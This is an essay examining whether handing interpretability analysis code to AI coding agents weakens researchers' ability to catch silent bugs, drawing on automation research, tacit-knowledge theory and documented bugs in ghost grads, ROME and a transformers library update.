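# Does delegating research code to AI erode the expertise needed to catch interpretability bugs?

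## Interpretability code, silent bugs and the claim about expertise

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result into a prediction of the next word. Training sets the details of that arithmetic, so even the people who built a model cannot look up why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to work this out mainly by using analysis code. These programs, often short, run text through a model, record some of the numbers along the way, sometimes change them, and measure the effect.

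Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input, now write most of the code at some leading AI laboratories. Delegating to an agent code that a researcher would otherwise have written saves a great deal of time, but a researcher who no longer writes analysis code may lose, or never acquire, the understanding needed to notice that the code is wrong and the result false. No study appears to have measured this directly in interpretability researchers, so the argument has to draw on bugs that came to light, failed replications, and what happened to programmers, pilots and doctors who handed part of their work to machines.

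### From prompts to a claim about the model

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still often use for practice, keeps track of whether a film review is favourable. The researcher collects 100 glowing reviews and 100 damning ones. The code splits each review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the model's twelve layers. Each layer produces a list of 768 numbers for every token. These are activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. The code saves one list per review, such as the one for the last token after layer six, in a table of 200 rows and 768 columns.

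The researcher then averages the table's rows for the positive reviews and subtracts the average of the rows for the negative ones. The result is a list of 768 numbers, which defines a direction in a 768-dimensional space. To test this direction, the code takes reviews not used to compute it and measures how far along it each one lies. If the positive reviews lie far along it and the negative ones do not, a histogram of the scores has two separate humps, and the researcher concludes that the model represents sentiment as a direction at layer six. The whole analysis, from the reviews to this conclusion, takes perhaps thirty lines of Python.

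Published work uses more elaborate versions of the same steps. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the text from the activations. High accuracy suggests that the activations contain information about the property, though the model may not use it. With 768 columns and only 200 rows, a weighted sum can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so accuracy is informative only on texts outside the training set.

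Activation patching tests which internal information a model uses to produce its output. The code runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies activations from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. For example, the code might copy activations from a prompt about the capital of France into a run about the capital of Italy. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied activations probably encode the country.

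A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features chosen from thousands. They then try to interpret each feature, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

A steering vector is a direction that the code adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The arrow from the film reviews could serve as one. If it represents what the researcher thinks it does, adding it while the model writes should make the writing more favourable.

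All four methods depend on reading or overwriting the right numbers at the right moment, which is fiddly. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), which presents a software library of the same name, describes the obstacles. Different models name their parts differently. GPT-2's layers are under `model.transformer.h`, while those of Meta's LLaMA are under `model.model.layers`. Some models' layers return their activations directly, and others return them inside a tuple, a kind of list. An older library, TransformerLens, avoids these differences by rebuilding every model to a single pattern, but the rebuilt model may differ subtly from the original.

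### Why wrong code still produces plots

The instruction "take the last token" can cause a silent bug. Models process texts in batches, and all texts in a batch must have the same length, so the code fills up the short ones with meaningless padding tokens. If the padding goes at the end, the last token of every review except the longest in its batch is padding. If damning reviews tend to be longer than glowing ones, their last token will more often be a real word, while the last token of glowing reviews will mostly be padding. The two groups can then separate very well because of length rather than sentiment. The fresh reviews pass through the same code, so the test succeeds on them too. No error message appears, the histogram has its two humps, and the researcher reaches the expected conclusion.

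A silent bug is a coding error that raises no error message and yields a plausible but wrong result. It can produce a false negative. For example, if a patching script never writes the copied activations into the second run, the output stays the same, and the researcher may conclude that the part of the network being tested does not matter.

A design error is a flaw in the experiment itself, so it remains even if the code does what the researcher intended. Suppose the padding is handled correctly, but all the positive reviews are of comedies and all the negative ones are of horror films. The arrow may then point from horror to comedy rather than from negative to positive. Reading the code won't reveal this, but someone who has never seen the code could spot it by looking at the list of films. The researcher can fix it by adding a control, such as a set of positive reviews of horror films.

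The distinction matters here because delegating code is most directly relevant to silent bugs. It blurs, however, when the researcher also delegates the method. Someone who asks an agent to "find out whether the model tracks sentiment" hasn't decided which token to use, so the padding mistake doesn't strictly contradict their intentions. A workable test is to compare the code with the method described in the eventual paper. If the paper describes using the last word of each review but the code uses a padding token, the code has a bug, whoever chose the token.

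In most software, someone eventually notices a serious fault because customers complain or totals don't add up. Some AI research has a similar safeguard. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on how far the company has automated its own work, describes a recurring test in which its model Claude must make a small training program run faster. The goal, metric and correctness checks are fixed in advance, so a program that gains speed by computing the wrong thing should fail. By April 2026 Claude was achieving a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Interpretability experiments seldom have such checks, because the correct answer is what the researcher is trying to find out. Researchers must instead rely on their sense of what a believable result looks like. Because people look for bugs when a result seems odd, they can miss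 a dangerous silent bug, which produces a result that looks fine.

Such bugs occur in practice. Dumas notes that one update to the widely used Hugging Face transformers library changed what the layers of two model families return, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Automatic checks can catch some of these problems. When nnterp loads a model, it checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to one, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers does not break the order of cause and effect. The padded film reviews would pass all four checks because the researcher's own script selects the wrong token. The steering test is more likely to expose the bug, since the faulty arrow would probably not make the model's writing more favourable. Even then, the researcher could blame a badly chosen layer or too weak a push.

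### How far researchers delegate the code

A researcher who delegates the film review experiment describes it in a paragraph, gives the agent access to a machine with the model on it, and turns to something else. The agent writes the script, runs it, and fixes errors until it no longer crashes. After some minutes it returns a plot and a short summary. The researcher has skipped the afternoon of work in which they would have printed a few rows of the table, seen padding where a word should be, and wondered about it.

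Claude's share of Anthropic's code contributions was more than 90% in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). This latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the revised prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 2 November 2026. The company had reported more than 80% in May, and the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI-generated code rose from 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 to 50% a year later and has since reached 75%, with human developers reviewing it. The evidence for OpenAI is anecdotal. Fortune (2026) quoted one of its researchers, who posts as Roon, as saying "100%, I don't write code anymore".

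These percentages mostly describe products and infrastructure, and none of them isolates interpretability. According to a footnote in Anthropic's essay, the May figure counted only lines merged into production that the company could attribute to Claude, whereas its leadership's public estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Analysis code for interpretability is mostly experimental, so the broader estimate, though rough, is probably the better guide.

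Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of their study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), which is more work than anyone can follow. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and they call human attention the bottleneck. Anthropic's own essay reports the same bottleneck in code review. Researchers at universities or in small organisations may delegate much less or use weaker agents, so the figures from the laboratories are best read as ahead of general practice.

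### The claim, step by step

Put as an argument, the worry about expertise runs like this:

1. Interpretability code contains silent bugs often enough to matter, and some of them change the conclusion.
2. Researchers catch a good share of these bugs themselves, because they understand the code and know what its output ought to look like.
3. Delegation lowers the share they catch.
4. Neither cleaner code from the agents nor automated checking makes up for the loss.
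5. More false results therefore reach papers, and other work builds on them.

Each step can fail separately. For instance, if researchers never caught many silent bugs, there is little for delegation to erode. The claim's central step is that delegation lowers the detection rate, meaning the share of existing errors that a person or procedure finds. Delegation could do this in four ways.

Newcomers who have always had an agent may never develop the skill in the first place. They may never have built a probe, watched it score 100%, and spent an evening discovering that the labels had leaked into the input. If episodes like that teach people what to be suspicious of, those who skip them start work without that suspicion. This risk applies to beginners, who make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's new technical hires. According to the Korean summary, the junior share fell from 27% to 9%, so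 much of this skill will have to be developed elsewhere.

Experienced researchers face skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Someone who debugged analysis code every week until 2025 and has hardly touched any since may now be slower at it, or may miss problems they once noticed easily.

A researcher whose skills have not eroded can still lack code familiarity, which is knowledge of how a particular piece of code works. A researcher who writes the line that selects the last token has at least a moment to ask which token that will be. If they receive a finished 400-line script instead, they must find that line without knowing that it is the one that matters.

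The remaining route to missed bugs is complacency, which means checking an automated system less carefully than one could because it usually works. The researcher might be able to find the padding bug in five minutes but not look for it because the last thirty scripts were fine. Researchers can also miss bugs because they lack the time to check, even if they don't trust the system too much. This may be the more common cause, since agents work nineteen hours for every human hour.

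The routes call for different remedies and show up in different kinds of study. A researcher can regain familiarity with a script in about an hour by reading it line by line, but may need months to build a skill that never formed. An afternoon's experiment can show missing familiarity or careless checking, but not decay, which takes longer to set in. Evidence for one route is therefore weak evidence for the others, and finding that people overlook bugs in AI-written code does not by itself show that their expertise has eroded.

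### Bug rates, detection and volume

The claim also needs some arithmetic, because detection is only one of the quantities that delegation changes. Let b be the share of results whose code has a silent bug when it is first written, and d the detection rate. Assume that researchers repair the bugs they find. The share of results that go out with an undetected bug is then

u = b(1 − d)

In an invented example, a researcher who codes by hand produces 10 results in a year, 30% of them with a silent bug, and catches 70% of the bugs. The share of results with an uncaught bug is u = 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, or 0.9 bad results. With agents, the same researcher produces 40 results in a year. The agents write cleaner code, so only 20% of the results have a bug, but the researcher now catches only half of the bugs. That makes u = 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, or 4 bad results. The table adds three variations.

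| Case | Results | b | d | u | Results with an undetected bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 9% | 0.9 |
| With agents | 40 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10% | 4 |
| With agents, code no cleaner than by hand | 40 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15% | 6 |
| With agents, detection at 55% | 40 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 9% | 3.6 |
| With agents, detection at 89% | 40 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 2% | 0.9 |

In this example, a fall in detection from 70% to 50% is a serious loss of vigilance, but it raises the share of bad results by only one percentage point because the agents make fewer mistakes. As long as d stays at 0.55 or above, u does not rise at all. The number of bad results, however, roughly quadruples even at d = 0.55. To hold that number at 0.9, the researcher would have to catch about 89% of the bugs, far more than the 70% caught when coding by hand. Sound results also increase, from about 9 to 36, so a reader who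 picks a paper at random is hardly worse off. The larger number of bad results does harm if the people who replicate and correct published work cannot keep up with the volume.

A small change in the assumptions can reverse this comparison. If researchers discard a result when they find a bug, instead of repairing it, the share of remaining results that contain a bug is b(1 − d)/(1 − bd). This is 11.4% by hand and 11.1% with agents, so delegation does slightly better.

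Real values for b, d and the number of results are hard to find. On bug rates, many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. According to the Korean summary, engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code, though who adopted agents, and when, was not random. These rates offer little reassurance about silent bugs, because people revert code when they discover something wrong with it, and a one-off analysis script with an undiscovered bug stays in place.

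Output has certainly grown, but lines of code exaggerate the increase. Europa Press reports that the average Anthropic engineer's daily output in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. When Anthropic's figure for the typical engineer was eight times, the company warned that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. The fourfold increase in the invented example is in line with what Anthropic's research staff estimated for themselves in a March 2026 poll, though the company thinks their estimate is somewhat high.

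The detection rate depends on the bugs as well as on the person looking for them. An agent that inspects its own output will remove the easy silent bugs first, such as an all-zero column of activations, and leave the human with those that anyone would struggle to find. Both b and d then fall, even though the researcher's skill hasn't changed. A lower detection rate is evidence of lost expertise only if the bugs are about as hard to find as the ones researchers used to write themselves.

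## Whether judging code requires the ability to write it

Delegation can erode the ability to catch silent bugs only if that ability comes partly from writing code. It might not. Doctors diagnose diseases they have never had, and some good coaches were never good players. The argument that analysis code is different has four premises:

1. To notice a subtle error, a researcher needs an expectation of what a correct result would look like.
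2. Part of that expectation is tacit knowledge, meaning that it shows in what the person can do or notice but the person cannot fully state it.
3. People acquire the tacit part by building and debugging analyses themselves.
4. Delegating the code to an agent removes that practice.

The texts behind these premises are decades older than coding agents. Michael Polanyi was a chemist turned philosopher, Harry Collins is a sociologist of science, Peter Naur was a computer scientist, and Lisanne Bainbridge is a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms. Only Naur wrote about programming, so the argument depends a good deal on how well the other cases apply to it.

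### What a researcher expects to see

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why watching a machine do a job is often no easier than doing it. In the plants she discussed, automatic systems ran the process, and the human operator had to notice when they went wrong. In a batch process, a variable such as temperature must follow a particular course over time, so the operator can judge a reading only by knowing what it should be at that moment. This takes special training or special displays.

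*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a group that had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group set out to extend it, with the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice from the first group. Several of the second group's main proposals didn't use features that the documentation discussed at length, and relied instead on patches that would have ruined the compiler's design. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simpler solutions.

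Those patches might have worked, though, so the authors were judging design rather than catching false output. Naur's other case is closer to debugging. Programmers who had worked full time for years on a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories diagnosed its faults almost entirely from the annotated code and what they already knew. But they were looking for the cause of a problem that was already visible, whereas with a silent bug someone first has to suspect that a problem exists.

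A general idea of the answer is not enough for that, and can even be harmful. The researcher with the padded film reviews expected two humps and got them. A more specific expectation would have helped, such as what the rows of the table should contain or how cleanly two groups of reviews usually separate.

### Knowledge that practitioners cannot write down

Some expectations are easy to state, such as that probabilities sum to one, but others are as hard to put into words as how we recognise a face. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, distinguished between attending to something and relying on it to attend to something else. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on many small movements, and cannot say how they combine to keep the bicycle balanced. Polanyi held that judgement works the same way. For example, the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice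 and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking. As Polanyi put it in *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell". A researcher who finds a histogram "too clean" before being able to say why would be relying on this kind of knowledge.

Collins found that scientists relied on tacit knowledge in the laboratory. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a new type of gas laser, and at five in North America from which the technique had spread. Nobody he spoke to had made one work from written sources alone, though several had tried. One group built a seemingly exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges.

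Part of the trouble was that the scientists with working lasers did not know which features mattered. One experienced builder saw that another laboratory's laser depended on its transformer's inductance, which people then considered insignificant. Conversely, one source laboratory gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. One group found this impossible. Two others had complete success without it, one by filing the electrodes roughly to shape and the other by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

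Not all of the missing knowledge was tacit, since some scientists deliberately kept details from competitors. Collins also acknowledged that his case, a new and hands-on technique, suited his thesis unusually well, though Collins (2001) lists similar findings on nuclear weapons, biological procedures and veterinary surgery. A more important difference from interpretability research is that a laser either fires or doesn't, so the scientists who lacked the crucial knowledge at least knew that they had failed. Faulty interpretability code can still produce a plot, so a researcher who lacks the knowledge to spot the bug may not realize that anything is wrong.

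*Knowledge as Code* (2026) rejects the idea that such knowledge has to live in people's heads. Coding agents remember nothing between sessions, so the understanding behind a program must be stored outside them, mainly in the code, where anyone can inspect, run and verify it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) takes a middle position. It acknowledges that, in Naur's view, only the programmer carries this understanding, but holds that well-written prose can convey it.

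The objection holds for errors that somebody has already understood. Once one researcher has run into the padding problem and understood it, "check that the selected token is a real word" becomes a one-line test that any agent can run. Polanyi accepted that people can make tacit knowledge partly explicit by attending to its details, although he thought the result always incomplete. Repeating an experiment can prompt this kind of attention. *Replication after Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2026), an ethnography of psychologists who redo earlier studies, observed that replication makes researchers reflect on the role of skill and experience. Tacit knowledge therefore matters most for errors that nobody has yet turned into a test.

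### Learning by building and learning by talking

Naur, borrowing from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, called the understanding a programmer builds up of a program a "theory". Someone who has this theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify how it is written, and see how to change it when circumstances change. For the film reviews, this would include knowing that one index stands for the last word of a review, and what happens to that index when the reviews differ in length. Naur believed that newcomers acquire a program's theory by working beside the people who have it, and that recovering it from documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

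Naur's claim is about familiarity with particular code, and his examples were large programs. It seems much too strong for a 400-line script that a competent person can read in an hour. It supports the premise about building and debugging only indirectly, if familiarity with many scripts gives a person a general sense of how scripts go wrong. The evidence is also thin, since Naur relied on his own experience and that of people he knew, and he remarked that nobody seemed to have tested programming methods properly in controlled experiments.

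Bainbridge argues more generally that operators who face an unusual situation need knowledge of the process that develops only through using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. People who are taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it or remember it.

Polanyi's own examples suggest that the practice can consist of judging things rather than making them. Medical students learn diagnosis at the bedside, and taxonomists become experts by classifying insects for years, both at first under a teacher who corrects them. Similarly, a researcher could learn to recognise faulty scripts by judging hundreds that agents had written, if someone later revealed which ones were faulty, but this seldom happens with silent bugs. Programmers get feedback as they write code, when a line prints something they didn't expect.

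Collins and Robert Evans went further and separated judgement from practice. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to carry out a specialist practice, from interactional expertise, fluency in the language of that practice. People can become fluent through long immersion in practitioners' talk. This doesn't enable them to do the work, but Collins and Evans hold that their understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. Managers of technical projects, peer reviewers and coaches depend on interactional expertise.

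Collins was his own best example. After nearly a decade among gravitational wave physicists, he passed as one in an imitation game, in which judges try to tell a pretender from a real specialist by their answers. In 2000 he had argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves. Barish maintained that no unknown source of noise could spoil the planned four-kilometre instruments, because a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large instruments would need. It hadn't, and Barish conceded that adding it could introduce new noise, though he considered such noise technical rather than fundamental.

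A supervisor who built probes for years but no longer codes may still talk to students about their experiments every week. By the standards of Collins and Evans, this person is very well placed to judge the students' work. The supervisor could ask how long the reviews in each group are, or which token the script selects, and expose the padding bug without anyone opening a file. If so, judging code does not require still writing it, and may not require ever having written it.

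Such questions only work if someone in the conversation knows the answer, as Barish knew how the prototype had been set up. A student whose agent wrote the script may reply in good faith, but wrongly, that the script takes the last word of each review. Collins himself once tried to use the physics he had learned to work out some principles of gravitational wave data analysis. He ended up disagreeing with the physicists and later called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. The imitation game he passed had excluded mathematical questions. Fluent talk may be least sufficient in data analysis, although one episode cannot establish that.

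Supervisors also judge the people who bring them results. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) lists clues that physicists used to assess colleagues' experiments, including past collaboration, a history of failures and the style of presentation. Managers who move between fields carry over a similar skill, such as knowing when to discount a scientist's enthusiasm for a favourite method. A supervisor who knows which students rush their work has no such history with a new agent, and the agent's report may be as fluent when the script is wrong as when it is right.

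The more serious limit is that a community, unlike an individual, cannot maintain the language of a practice without doing the practice. Collins and Evans suggest that someone who only talks about a practice will lose fluency in its language without regular contact with people who do it, though they add that the idea needs testing. One supervisor can therefore stop coding while five students continue. But if the students delegate everything too, the supervisor is learning from people who know no more about the code than the supervisor does.

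*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) notes that software development never required any one person to understand a whole system, only enough shared understanding across the team. Similarly, a field could perhaps manage with a minority who still write analyses by hand. The agent might also serve as a conversation partner, since it wrote and debugged the script and can answer questions about it. But agents are very good at clear explanations, and Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation of science can leave people feeling that they understand it when they don't.

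### Coding agents and compilers

Bainbridge is the main source for the claim that delegation takes away the practice people need. She argued that skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. She also reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Handling failures takes more skill than ordinary operation. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

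Some of this depends on how much time people have. Bainbridge's operators might have had only minutes to act, without the feel for the plant's current state that manual operators came in early to acquire. She concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Interpretability researchers can read the script carefully if they make the time. Bainbridge also proposed keeping operators in practice through a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, work on a simulator. A researcher could similarly write one analysis in ten by hand.

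A more radical reply is that the old practice is no longer worth keeping. Programmers once wrote assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual instructions. Most now write in languages such as C or Python, which other programs translate. Few of them could debug the assembly, but this rarely matters because their skill is now in the higher-level languages. Perhaps interpretability researchers will likewise become experts in specifying experiments, as some AI researchers say of their own work.

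In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026), the existing agent Claude Code produced a working coding agent from a 926-word specification that a language model had written. The new agent then produced another from the same specification, much as a compiler can compile its own source code. If 926 words of English are enough to reproduce the program, the English seems to be the real source and the code a by-product.

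Programmers could safely forget assembly, however, because a compiler preserves meaning. *Semantics-Preserving Compilers via Operadic Algebras and Factorization Algebras* (2026) makes this part of its definition, requiring the translated program to keep the semantics of the original. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) describes the usual route from C to assembly as a series of rewrites and "lowerings" through an intermediate language. The program's meaning is already settled at each of these steps.

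A request in English doesn't fully determine what the program will do. "Take the last token" may refer to the last position in the padded text or to the last real word, and the agent has to choose. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) contrasts older, rule-driven code generators with generation by agents, which it calls "stochastic", meaning that the same request can produce different programs. But even an agent that always made the same choice could always choose the padding, so the main problem is the ambiguity of the request rather than randomness. Someone who has checked only the request therefore still has to check the Python, even though someone who has checked the Python can usually ignore the assembly, because the Python determines what will happen.

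A request that specified every such choice would be nearly as technical as the script, and the researcher would need the same knowledge to write it as to catch the bug. Compilers also contain errors, but thousands of people use the same compiler, so its errors tend to be found, and a single repair helps everyone. An agent may write an analysis script that one person runs once, so its errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

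Proposals to treat agents like compilers generally add a check on the output. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* relies on an external oracle, an independent way to tell whether the generated program is right, and *Agentic Code Optimization* includes a testing agent in its design. Monperrus's new agent had to do an agent's job, which tested whether it worked. The comparison with compilers is therefore reasonable for parts of an interpretability project that have a similar check, such as loading a model or speeding up a slow loop without changing its output. It is weakest for the few lines that define what the experiment measures.

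### Knowledge of code and knowledge of models

"Expertise" covers both programming and an understanding of how language models behave, and delegation threatens one more than the other. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026), which draws on interviews, found that the understanding behind research software comes from collaboration between people who know different things, such as the scientific theory, the software and how it runs in practice. In interpretability, one person often has to know several of these things.

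Someone who understands models can notice signs of the padding bug without having read the code. Before GPT-2's first layer runs, a token's activations reflect little more than the token itself and its position. The last token of a review is usually a full stop, whether the review is positive or negative, so if the two groups already separate at that point, sentiment is an unlikely explanation. Similarly, replacing activations with different ones nearly always changes the output at least slightly, so an effect of exactly zero suggests that a patching script replaced nothing. Locating the fault in either case then takes knowledge of code.

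Other bugs look like normal model behaviour. Suppose a steering script adds its vector to the first item that a layer returns. In one version of a library, that item holds the activations for every text in the batch. After an update of the kind Dumas describes, the layer returns the activations directly, so the first item holds only the first text's activations, and the script steers only one text in a batch of eight. The average effect then looks weak. Weak effects are common enough with steering vectors that a specialist in models might not notice anything wrong. Someone who knows the library, or who prints the shape of the array, is much more likely to catch the bug.

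Programming skill doesn't help catch design errors, such as using only reviews of comedies as the favourable examples. A researcher who delegates the code and uses the saved time to work on controls might catch more of these errors than before.

Delegation most directly removes practice in programming. Researchers still learn about models from their results, but they also base their expectations on those results. Someone who has seen only steering experiments in which a bug limits the steering to one text in eight will come to regard weak effects as typical, and may then suspect a bug when a correct script produces stronger ones.

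### What theory predicts

If the four premises hold, newcomers who have always delegated should miss more silent bugs than veterans who delegate just as much. The difference should be largest for bugs that look like ordinary model behaviour and that no existing test covers, and it should disappear for design errors. Researchers who still write an occasional analysis should keep more of their skill than those who write none. Supervisors who don't code should do well as long as the people around them still do.

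None of the classic texts shows how large these effects are or how much practice is enough. The size matters because cleaner code from agents could offset a small loss in people's ability to catch bugs, but not a large one. Bainbridge's argument is equally consistent with a small or a large loss.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an experiment on how well developers understand code they produced themselves, notes that few empirical studies have examined developers' failure to understand particular pieces of software. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has traced which practices prevent this loss of understanding outside the classroom. A direct test for interpretability would give the same scripts, with planted bugs, to researchers who write their own analysis code and to researchers who stopped a year ago. It would then be repeated with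 beginners who never started writing their own.

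## Documented bugs in interpretability code

Until someone runs such a test, the closest evidence is researchers' public reports of bugs they found in their own or each other's code. These reports show what revealed each bug and, in most cases, what the finder had to know.

### Ghost grads

Many of a sparse autoencoder's features may die during training, meaning that they stop responding to any input. *A note on ghost grads* explains why they stay dead. The autoencoder computes a score for each feature and replaces negative scores with zero. Training adjusts a feature's weights according to how a small change in them would alter the error. If the score is negative on every input, a small change doesn't alter the error, so the weights stay the same.

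In January 2024 Anthropic proposed a remedy called ghost grads. The code first picks out the dead features. It then recomputes their activations with the exponential function, which is never exactly zero, so training can move them again. Finally, it adds a term to the training loss:

L = ‖γWf − (x − x̂)‖²

Here x is the model's activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, f is the recomputed activations of the dead features, W is the matrix that turns features back into activations, and γ is a scaling factor. The term trains the dead features to reconstruct x − x̂, the part of x that the living features do not reconstruct.

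A month later, in the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, Tom Conerly reported that a bug in his team's code had marked every feature as dead for the first K steps of training, so the code applied ghost grads to all of them. When the team fixed the bug, the training loss got worse. Conerly wrote that the team did not really understand why or when ghost grads helped.

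Conerly didn't describe how the team found the bug, but they can't have found it through a disappointing loss. A researcher who looks for bugs only when a number seems bad would have missed it. Counting the dead features after the first step would have exposed it, because the count would have included every feature. The bug could also have done harm despite the better loss. In the same issue, another group at Anthropic described a change to the training penalty that improved the autoencoders' scores but made their features much harder to interpret.

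If the bug was already in the code behind the January results, anyone who correctly implemented the published description was running a different method from Anthropic's.

In the March 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team wrote that several earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference after other changes, "including bug fixes". A notice on the February page includes ghost grads among the affected methods. The team later left ghost grads out of a training recipe published in Transformer Circuits Thread because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. Ghost grads may therefore have looked useful partly because they made up for faults elsewhere in the code. But Anthropic didn't separate the effect of the bug fixes from that of the other changes, so better settings could also explain why ghost grads stopped making a difference.

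*A note on ghost grads* reports a different mistake in a couple of independent implementations of the same method. An autoencoder adds a fixed list of numbers, the decoder bias b, to every reconstruction x̂. The dead features should approximate the residual, x − x̂, which already accounts for b. The faulty code added b to their output as well, which trained them to approximate x − x̂ − b. Such code runs normally and can still revive features. To spot the extra b, a reader has to work out which terms the residual already contains.

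An error can also start in the published text. Anthropic's January 2025 *Circuits Updates* originally gave the range for the autoencoder's starting weights as −1/n to 1/n, where n is the width of the activations. Anthropic later corrected the range to −1/√n to 1/√n. At GPT-2's width of 768, the misprinted limits are about 28 times too small (±0.0013 instead of ±0.036). Each feature's vector then starts with a length of about 0.02, instead of the roughly 0.58 that the corrected limits give at any width. Anyone who followed the first version, person or coding agent, would have written code that matched the text exactly, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. Someone who knew why people usually scale starting weights by 1/√n might have caught it.

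### An equation and its code

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), introduced in 2022, changes a single fact in a language model by altering one of its weight matrices. For example, an edit might make the model name the wrestler John Cena as president of the United States. Three teams later noticed that some single edits broke the whole model, which could then repeat one word over and over. The first team called these "disabling edits". ROME seemed unable to change some facts without breaking the model.

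Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapse to a discrepancy between ROME's paper and its code. ROME represents a phrase such as "The president of the USA is" by a list of numbers called a key, k, and the new answer by another list, v. The paper changes the original matrix W by

Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is a fixed matrix. To make an edit work for different wordings, k is an average over several versions of the phrase, each with random text in front of it. But the code used this average in only two of the four places where k appears. In the other two it used k°, the key for the phrase on its own:

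Δ = (v − Wk°) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

The denominator in the paper's version is a kind of squared length, so it is positive for any nonzero key. In the code's version, it combines two different keys and can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) identifies the same discrepancy as one cause and the unusual way models represent the first token of a text as another. When no text precedes the phrase, it begins at that first position, so k° can be very different from k.

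The bug had little effect on ROME's score on its usual benchmark, which combines measures of whether the edit worked, whether it carried over to paraphrases, and whether it left other facts alone. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 separate edits to each of two models, starting from the unedited model each time. On GPT-J, the original code scored 89.32 and the corrected code 92.22. On GPT2-XL, the original code scored slightly higher, at 89.35 against 89.18. The difference became obvious only when they made all 5,000 edits to the same copy of GPT-J, one after another. The original code then scored 57.53 and the corrected code 80.20.

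Gupta and colleagues measured the size of each update and saw that some edits produced very large updates that formed a separate cluster. They spent a long time looking for the cause in ROME's mathematics and found none, then turned to the code, where they found discrepancies they described as "seemingly benign". They also tested a version with k° in all four places. It scored 75.64 on the successive edits and made much smaller updates, which suggests that mixing the two keys caused the damage. Even the corrected code slowly degrades a model over thousands of edits, so part of the reported problem was real.

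### A library update that changed the meaning of a line

ROME's bug was in the code from the start, but correct code can also become wrong when software it depends on changes. Dumas traced the silent bugs mentioned earlier to version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library. Before that version, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a tuple whose first item held the activations. From that version on, they returned the activations directly as a tensor, a multidimensional array of numbers. Hugging Face's release notes for 4.54.0 listed six breaking changes, but not this one.

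Researchers usually wrote `output[0]` to take the activations out of the tuple. On a tensor, the same expression selects only the first text in the batch, which is why the earlier steering script affected one text in eight. Code that passed layer outputs back to the library was more likely to crash. *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (sbhavani, 2026) repaired an NVIDIA example whose custom layer still returned a tuple when the library expected a tensor. That program stopped working, so its users knew something was wrong.

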